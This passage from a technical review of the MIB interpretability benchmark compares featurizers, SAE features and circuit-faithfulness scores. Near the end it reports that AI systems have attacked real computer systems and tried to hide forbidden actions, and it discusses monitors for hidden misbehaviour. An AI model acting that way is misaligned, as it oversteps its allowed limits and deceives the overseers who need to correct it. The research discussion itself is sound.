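DAS does best again, though only narrowly on position. Its errors are also large, since a mean squared error of 2.08 corresponds to a typical error of about 1.4, and swapping the name should change the gap by only 1.5. Some of that error must come from the formula, which predicts the same gap for every sentence, so the table is more useful for ranking methods than for judging whether any of them isolated the name signal.

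### The carry that seemed to be there

The addition scores are low, but on half of the counterfactuals, both DAS and the full-vector swap seemed to locate the carry in Llama-3.1, at the last token in the middle layers. These counterfactuals flip the carry but keep the tens digits the same, such as 11 + 71 for 17 + 75. (One sentence in the paper describes them as leaving the carry unchanged, but the paper's example and appendix show that they flip it.)

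However, other values change along with the carry. The answer to 17 + 75 is 92, and with the carry set to 0 the causal model gives 82. But 82 is also the ordinary answer to 11 + 71, so a method could pass by copying the tens digit of that answer, or even the whole answer, without touching a carry variable. Mueller and colleagues think the features probably held the tens digit, which in these pairs changes exactly when the carry does.

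The other half of the counterfactuals are random sums, where this shortcut fails. If the original sum is 17 + 25 and the counterfactual is 30 + 47, copying the counterfactual's whole answer would give 77 instead of the expected 32. The apparent success disappeared on random sums, a result that Mueller and colleagues describe as a total failure.

DAS's score of 54 on Llama-3.1 averages the two kinds of counterfactual, so it overstates the evidence for a carry. A method that changed nothing would average about 25, because it would be right on about half of the random pairs, where the two carries are equal, and on none of the pairs of the other kind. Gemma-2 did no better than chance, with means from 29 to 33.

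The models may not use a carry. Mueller and colleagues also suggest that the carry could exist in a non-linear form that these methods cannot isolate. Their results do not distinguish between these explanations.

### Are SAE features any better than neurons?

Mueller and colleagues conclude that SAE features are no better than neurons for finding causal variables, and their scores support this. Neurons have the higher mean score in all 16 comparisons, by about 7 points on average. SAE features lead only at the best layer, in three comparisons on Gemma-2 (the carry, continents and languages), each by one point. Their claim that SAE features are the worst option apart from the full vector is too strong, because SAE features have a higher mean score than principal components in 10 of the 16 comparisons.

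Parts of the test put SAEs at a disadvantage. An SAE cannot rebuild a hidden vector exactly, so MIB adds the leftover error from the original prompt back in after each swap. The swap therefore cannot change any part of a variable that sits in that error. Masks over neurons have no such error. An SAE also has far more features than the vector has dimensions, so the mask has more to choose from, with only about 300 training examples in the multiple-choice task. SAEs better than the public ones might score higher.

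A more basic limit is that MIB specifies every variable in advance. Much of the appeal of SAEs is that they might reveal concepts nobody thought to look for, and this track does not test whether they do.

*AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) found a similar weakness with a different test. It compared methods on two sizes of Gemma-2 for detecting a concept in text and for steering, which means changing the model's internal values so that its answers include the concept. In detection, where guessing would score 0.5, SAEs got 0.70, while simply taking the difference between the average vectors with and without the concept got 0.94. In steering, scored from 0 to 2, SAEs got 0.17, the difference method 0.24 and ordinary prompting 0.89.

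Wu and colleagues attribute part of this to poor automatic labels for the SAE features. When they used labelled examples to choose the features instead, the detection score rose to 0.92 but the steering score stayed at 0.16. MIB also chooses features with supervision, using masks, so poor labels cannot explain its result.

In *Steering LLMs?*, Jørgensen and Hansen (2026) argue that AxBench underestimated SAEs. They matched SAE features to the tags that users give to Stack Exchange posts, kept the best matches, and tuned the steering strength for each. On several forums, SAE steering came close to AxBench's score for LoRA, a light form of fine-tuning, though it trailed prompting. But that LoRA score was measured on AxBench's original concepts. Prompting scored higher on the new concepts than on the original ones, so LoRA might have too. The study is good evidence that some SAE features steer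 well, but it did not compare them with neurons.

In the study that tested RelP on circuits, Arora and colleagues found that neurons can form circuits as small as those built from SAE features. MIB reports a similar result, but uses "neuron" to mean something different. On most tasks, MIB's variable track masks dimensions of the residual stream. Arora and colleagues use the units inside an MLP block, before the block converts them into its output to the residual stream. A non-linear function acts separately on each of these units, but not on each output dimension, and Arora and colleagues think this encourages the model to give individual units a meaning.

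On a subject–verb agreement task with Llama-3.1, circuits made of inner MLP units were about 100 times smaller than circuits made of MLP output dimensions. With RelP, around 200 units were enough for near-perfect faithfulness, which closed the remaining gap with SAEs. On questions that require going from a city to its state to the state's capital, Arora and colleagues found small groups of units that handled the intermediate step, and could change the answer by steering those units. Both papers weaken the case that SAEs are needed, but neither confirms the other's result.

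### More flexible featurizers

DAS can find only linear directions. In the 2025 shared task, Lea Hirlimann's team made the only entries in the variable track, two extensions of DAS. The "orthogonal" version passes the features through tanh, a function that squeezes numbers into the range from −1 to 1. The "non-linear" version also adds a small neural network. Arad and colleagues report these scores:

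| Variable | Model | DAS | Orthogonal | Non-linear |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RAVEL: continent | Llama-3.1 | 75 (83) | 84 (89) | 83 (89) |
| RAVEL: country | Llama-3.1 | 58 (64) | 70 (79) | 70 (78) |
| RAVEL: language | Llama-3.1 | 63 (70) | 72 (79) | 72 (79) |
| Multiple choice: position | Llama-3.1 | 77 (91) | no entry | 81 (94) |
| Multiple choice: letter | Llama-3.1 | 94 (100) | no entry | 95 (100) |
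| Multiple choice: position | Qwen-2.5 | 78 (100) | 78 (100) | 81 (100) |
| Multiple choice: letter | Qwen-2.5 | 86 (95) | 90 (98) | 89 (98) |
| Addition: carry | Llama-3.1 | 54 (65) | 53 (65) | no entry |

There are substantial gains on RAVEL, smaller ones on multiple choice, and none on addition, so Arad and colleagues overstate the result when they describe significant gains across tasks.

### Can a featurizer find a variable that isn't there?

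A flexible featurizer might also score well by performing the computation itself instead of finding a variable the network uses. In *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) proved that an unrestricted featurizer can match any network that solves a task to any algorithm for that task. Their main assumptions, which they consider reasonable, are that every layer keeps enough information to tell all inputs apart and that, for every possible output, each layer has some hidden vector that produces it. A flexible enough featurizer can then identify the prompts. When it converts the swapped features back, it can produce a hidden vector that leads to the causal model's answer, so interchange intervention accuracy would be perfect whether or not the network used the variable.

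Their experiments show this can happen in practice. They trained featurizers on the Pythia language models, using IOI and a variable for the order of the names. A non-linear featurizer reached 100% accuracy on models with random weights, which cannot do the task. The 410-million-parameter model began to learn IOI only around training step 3,000, but an eight-layer featurizer had nearly perfect accuracy at every stage of training. The accuracy of linear featurizers followed the model's ability much more closely.

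Arad and colleagues cite this work, warn that non-linear featurizers may find features that the model does not contain, and say that the shared-task results need further validation.

Some evidence suggests the RAVEL gains are real. The orthogonal version did as well as the more flexible one, so extra flexibility probably did not produce the gains. The orthogonal version also failed to find a carry, which a featurizer able to invent any variable should have found. According to Arad and colleagues, the team used the added neural network only during training. If the final featurizer was linear, the proof does not apply to it directly. This evidence is not conclusive, especially since the non-linear version has no addition score.

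The most direct control would be to train the same featurizer on a copy of the language model with random weights. If the score barely drops, the featurizer is supplying the variable. MIB would have to relax its rule of using only prompts that the model answers correctly, since a random model would answer almost none of them correctly.

Another control is to test on names or cities that were absent from training. When Sutter and colleagues did this for IOI, their non-linear featurizer failed. MIB's IOI data already uses different names in each split, but Hirlimann's team did not enter that task.

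Researchers could also subtract the score that a featurizer gets when it learns arbitrary answers, as CausalGym does. This would be a useful check on DAS too, because Sutter and colleagues found that even linear featurizers sometimes scored higher than the model's accuracy on the task.

Finally, researchers could report accuracy alongside the complexity of the featurizer. That would show the trade-off between the two, but Sutter and colleagues know of no principled way to decide how much extra complexity a gain in accuracy justifies. They recommend deciding case by case, and using linear featurizers when there is reason to believe the model stores the variable linearly.

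## How researchers have used the benchmark, and what they dispute

The 2025 shared task attracted four teams with ten methods, eight in the circuit track and two in the variable track. Arad and colleagues call this a relatively small number, and the author lists suggest that even fewer separate groups took part. Eight of the nine people on Hirlimann's team in the variable track were also on Mondorf's team in the circuit track. The edge-selection entry had seven authors, four of whom had co-written MIB, and two of those four helped organise the competition. Brunello's team was the only one with no members on another team or among MIB's authors.

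The teams also covered only part of the benchmark. The edge-selection team entered nine of the circuit track's eleven combinations of task and ordinary language model, and the other two teams entered three each. In the variable track, nobody entered IOI or ARC. Arad and colleagues note that teams may have lacked memory or graphics cards before the deadline, so they warn against taking these gaps as a sign that the methods need too much computation. The rules may also have discouraged entries to the variable track, because each one needed a trained featurizer, its inverse, a list of features and sometimes the team's own code, while a circuit entry could be one file of edge scores per task and model.

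Outside the competition, researchers have mostly used MIB to test new methods, as with RelP and JuntaLearner. Some have used its results to choose a method for other work. Wu and Barez (2026), in *Query Circuits*, started from EAP-IG because it had been the most effective method on MIB, and based a new metric on CMD. Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, cite two of the shared-task entries in a study of how much the results of circuit discovery vary.

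### Can the score prefer the worse circuit?

When researchers overwrite everything outside a circuit, they also change the inputs to the parts inside it. A circuit might then score well because it still works with the replaced values, even if it matches the model's normal behaviour less closely than another circuit does. *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?* (Geng, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) calls this context distortion and tests how often it misleads. The paper mentions MIB only as related work, but it tests two of MIB's baselines, and ten of its fourteen tasks use InterpBench models.

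Their first experiment needed no search method:

1. Start from a known circuit and swap some of its parts for parts outside it, so that its size stays the same. The swaps ranged from one part to 75% of the circuit.
2. On 100 prompts, overwrite everything outside each circuit and score how closely its output probabilities match the full model's.
3. On 100 new prompts, count how often each circuit gives the full model's answer. (On one task, count correct answers instead.) The replaced values in this step always come from other prompts.
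4. Compare two circuits of the same size. If the one with the better score in step 2 does worse in step 3, the score has misranked the pair.

Four of the tasks use models trained on ordinary data rather than built around a known circuit. On these, the score misranked between 4.4% and 7.8% of pairs of edited circuits when the replacement values in step 2 also came from other prompts. Using zeros instead caused many more misrankings. On a task where GPT-2 must complete a date range with a later year, the rate rose from 4.4% to 53.4%.

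Geng and colleagues then compared circuits found by four search methods. ACDC removes edges that make little difference when patched, and Edge-SP trains a mask over the edges. The table shows the share of pairs that the score misranked on the same four tasks. For those pairs, it also shows the average loss in agreement, in percentage points, from following the score.

| Search method | Values from other prompts | Zeros |
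|---|---|---|
| Attribution patching (EAP) | 15.9% (1.82) | 44.1% (4.07) |
| EAP-IG | 24.4% (1.10) | 37.6% (1.44) |
| ACDC | 20.6% (0.87) | 39.9% (1.40) |
| Edge-SP | 13.2% (1.96) | 42.9% (11.75) |

These results support MIB's decision to patch from other prompts instead of using zeros, and show that most errors under that kind of patching are small. Among the edited circuits, the median loss was one percentage point, or one prompt out of 100, and only 333 of 2,879 misranked pairs lost five points or more. Some reversals of that size would happen by chance. Others could happen because step 2 compares whole probability distributions while step 3 counts only the top answer. But a score based on logit differences, the closest of the three scores to MIB's, did only slightly better, misranking 16.4% of pairs of discovered circuits compared with 18.0% for the original score.

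To test whether context distortion was the cause, Geng and colleagues took 100 misranked pairs and restored some of the full model's normal values outside the circuits, trying up to 50 random selections per pair. In 96 pairs, at least one selection meant that the score ranked the better circuit higher, both on the prompts used for the search and on new ones. In 60 pairs, restoring about 5% of the eligible places was enough. The values outside the circuits clearly affect the ranking. It is less clear whether context distortion caused the misrankings, because the restored values may carry information that the circuit would not have computed itself, as Geng and colleagues acknowledge. A useful control would be to run the same search on correctly ranked pairs and see how many it reverses.

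Step 3 also overwrites everything outside the circuit, so it measures agreement under the same kind of distortion. Geng and colleagues accept that a circuit could pass this step without being the model's actual mechanism. They found that two measures of behaviour often disagree about similar circuits.

That matters a lot to someone choosing one circuit from thirty similar candidates, but less to MIB, which ranks methods by averaging over circuit sizes. The study supports one of MIB's main rankings. Circuits from EAP-IG agreed with the full model more often than circuits from plain attribution patching on 13 of the 14 tasks, including all ten that use InterpBench models.

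### Scoring one prompt at a time

Wu and Barez wanted to explain why a model gives a particular answer to a particular question. The usual faithfulness score worked badly for this because it divides by the gap between the full model and the empty circuit. The average gap is substantial over many IOI prompts, but for one question it can be tiny or negative.

Three examples come from the marketing section of MMLU, a large multiple-choice exam, and use a version of Llama-3.2 with about a billion parameters. The first three columns of numbers show the probability of the right answer minus the average probability of the wrong ones. The changed prompt leaves out the information needed to answer.

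| Question | Full model | Full model, changed prompt | Circuit | Faithfulness | New metric (NDF) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −0.04 | −0.16 | 0.10 | 2.15 | 0.00 |
| 2 | 0.17 | 0.39 | 0.09 | 1.32 | 0.68 |
| 3 | 0.96 | 0.53 | −0.13 | −1.57 | 0.00 |

The problem is clearest in the second question, where the circuit scores 1.32, as if it outperformed the model, even though its preference for the right answer is weaker than the model's. This happens because the model did better on the changed prompt than on the original, which makes the gap between the two negative.

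Their replacement is normalized deviation faithfulness. In MIB's notation, where f is faithfulness, it is:

NDF = 1 − min(|1 − f|, 1)

CMD adds up the distance |1 − f| across circuit sizes. NDF measures the same distance at one size, caps it at 1, and reverses it so that higher is better. The cap stops one unusual question from dominating an average, but it discards information. Circuits with a faithfulness of 2.15 and −1.57 both get 0, even though the first overshoots the model and the second scores wrong answers above right ones.

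The cap is less necessary in MIB. The benchmark averages over many prompts and includes only task-model pairs where the model is at least 75% accurate, so the gap should rarely be close to zero.

Wu and Barez's results raise a more serious concern for MIB because they suggest that EAP-IG, its winning method, works less well on single prompts. When they limited EAP-IG to 1,000 of GPT-2's 32,491 edges, one circuit for the whole IOI task recovered roughly 65% of the model's performance, while circuits for individual prompts averaged less than 50%. On MMLU astronomy questions, tested on a different model, EAP-IG needed about 100,000 edges, a quarter of the total, before it beat randomly chosen edges.

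Wu and Barez blame noisy gradients, which averaging over many prompts smooths out, and the method's scoring of each edge separately. They noticed that a search on a paraphrase of a prompt could find a good circuit for the original when a search on the original failed. They therefore generated several candidate circuits and kept the best. For an MMLU question, circuits with 1.3% of the edges then recovered about 60% of the model's performance on average. EAP-IG's high rank on MIB is thus a good reason to try it first, but only weak evidence that it will explain a single answer.

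### Would the methods find something in an untrained network?

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) argues that many interpretability methods return plausible explanations even for networks with random weights, which have learned nothing. It compares this problem to a 2009 study in which neuroscientists showed photographs of people to a dead salmon in a brain scanner. A standard analysis found brain regions that seemed to respond, because it tested many places in the brain without correcting for the number of tests, and some looked active by chance. The paper does not cite MIB, but it discusses circuit faithfulness and interchange intervention accuracy.

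Its basic remedy is to run the same method on randomized copies of the network. If B is the number of copies, the p-value is:

p = (1 + number of copies that score at least as well as the real network) / (B + 1)

Twenty copies are enough to get just below 0.05. The paper applied this test to probes, using 100 copies. On BERT, an early language model, probes for whether a film review was positive beat guessing at every layer, but none reliably beat the randomized copies. Probes for parts of speech passed the test only in the middle layers. Probes for the location of places clearly beat the randomized copies in the last layers of a small Pythia model.

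MIB has two safeguards. Its random circuits test whether a method picks edges better than chance inside a trained model, and its held-out prompts test whether a result carries over to new inputs. Neither tests what the method would find in an untrained model. This matters most in the variable track, because Sutter and colleagues got perfect scores on models with random weights.

Complete randomization would be a strange test for circuits because an untrained model should have almost no consistent preference for "Mary" over "John", so calculating faithfulness would again mean dividing by a number close to zero. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* lists other controls that might suit MIB better, including partly trained models and models with only one block's weights randomized.

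The paper also recommends that researchers report uncertainty. MIB has an obvious weakness here because its multiple-choice task has only 50 prompts in each test set. If a method gets 77% of 50 pairs right, the usual 95% margin of error is about plus or minus 12 points. Comparing two methods on the same prompts is more precise, but a four-point lead, like the one the non-linear featurizer had over DAS for answer position in Llama-3.1, is a difference of two prompts out of 50. Averaging over layers doesn't help much because every layer uses the same prompts. With 1,000 prompts, as in IOI and arithmetic, the margin falls below three points. Arad and colleagues' results tables don't include margins of error.

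The deeper problem the paper raises is that several explanations can fit a network equally well, and more data would not solve it. In the paper's small example, two parts of a network, A and B, each copy the same input of 0 or 1, and the output is 1 if either part is 1. If researchers ablate the part left out of a circuit by setting it to zero, a circuit containing only A reproduces the output perfectly, and so does a circuit containing only B. The two circuits are the same size, so preferring the smallest one does not decide between them.

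A different experiment distinguishes the tied circuits. Setting A to 1 when the input is 0 makes the real network output 1, but the circuit with only B still outputs 0, so it is wrong. Setting B to 1 rules out the circuit with only A in the same way, which leaves the circuit with both. This is an interchange intervention, so MIB's variable track can distinguish some explanations that its circuit track cannot. However, according to the paper, high accuracy for one causal model does not rule out another that contradicts it.

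MIB can rank methods without identifying a single true circuit. It already does part of what the paper recommends, because its prompts, interventions and measure of error are public and fixed in advance. Its organisers could add margins of error and randomized controls without changing the tasks.

### Is localization the right thing to measure?

Google DeepMind's interpretability team has moved away from trying to reverse-engineer models in full. In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, Nanda, Engels and colleagues (2025) say that the team now works directly on problems that bear on whether artificial general intelligence goes well, and measures progress with proxy tasks, which are measurable stand-ins for those problems. They advise researchers to start with the simplest methods, such as prompting or reading the model's written reasoning, and to design new ones only if those fail. They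 say researchers can still follow their curiosity, but with a time limit and a proxy task as a check at the end.

In a talk about the change, *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, Nanda (2025) drew on Anthropic's research into whether a Claude Sonnet model recognises that it is being tested, in which simple steering worked better than more complex methods. Nanda had earlier proposed attribution patching, the basis of the methods that lead MIB's circuit track.

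Anthropic's team has made a similar change. It used to focus on breaking networks into interpretable components and describing how they interact. Lindsey reported in *Interpretability team priorities update* (3 December 2026) that over the past year the team had moved towards work likely to help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months.

One reason is that models increasingly solve tasks without writing down their reasoning, so reading what they do write may catch fewer problems. Lindsey reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving tasks this way. Another reason is that Claude and other AI systems have attacked real computer systems and tried to cover up forbidden actions, and investigators want to know why. The team also still plans to do basic research by studying model cognition at other levels of abstraction.

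Both posts set out a team's strategy and don't review MIB, but they imply a different test for a method. A monitor has to detect hidden misbehaviour in a large, current model, and a good score for finding the IOI circuit in GPT-2 is very indirect evidence that a method can do that.

Mueller and colleagues, by contrast, want to compare methods regardless of their application. There is a good case for this, because practical tasks can often be solved without localization. In AxBench, for example, prompting beat every other method at steering. When a localization method loses to such a solution, researchers learn that it was not the best method for the task, but not whether it found the right place in the model.

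Practical tasks can also mislead. *Balancing Rigor and Utility*, a review that broadly supports DeepMind's change, warns that, under Goodhart's law, a proxy is more likely to drift from the goal the more researchers optimise for it. MIB has the same weakness, since methods can raise CPR by finding circuits that behave less and less like the model. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* points out that a test of usefulness still needs controls and margins of error.

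A commenter on *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* objected more broadly that nobody can predict how the most important breakthroughs will prove useful, and that Newton and Darwin could not have justified their work in advance by its applications. This argument is a better defence of basic research in general than of MIB, although basic research does need a way to tell whether its methods are improving.

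A company choosing a monitor should test the candidates at monitoring, while someone developing a localization method will learn more from MIB about where it fails. Researchers could rank the same methods on MIB and on practical tasks such as monitoring to find out whether progress on one brings progress on the other. SAEs did poorly in both AxBench and MIB, which is a little evidence that the results agree.

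### Limits that MIB's authors acknowledge

Mueller and colleagues concede that their two tracks split a single problem. To explain how a model adds, for example, researchers need to know where it holds each quantity and how it combines them to get the answer. A method could do well in both tracks without producing a coherent explanation.

MIB also has no general score for completeness, meaning whether a circuit includes everything that contributes to the task. For example, a circuit for IOI that contains GPT-2's name movers but not their backups might still be highly faithful. But if researchers ablated that circuit and kept the rest of the model, the backups could produce the right name, which would show that the circuit was incomplete.

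In the variable track, the causal model may describe an algorithm that the language model does not use, and the carry may be an example of this. A low score could then reflect a poor hypothesis instead of a poor method, and researchers could learn little about which method is better from small differences between low scores. The benchmark covers only language models, so its rankings may not apply to networks that process images or other kinds of data.
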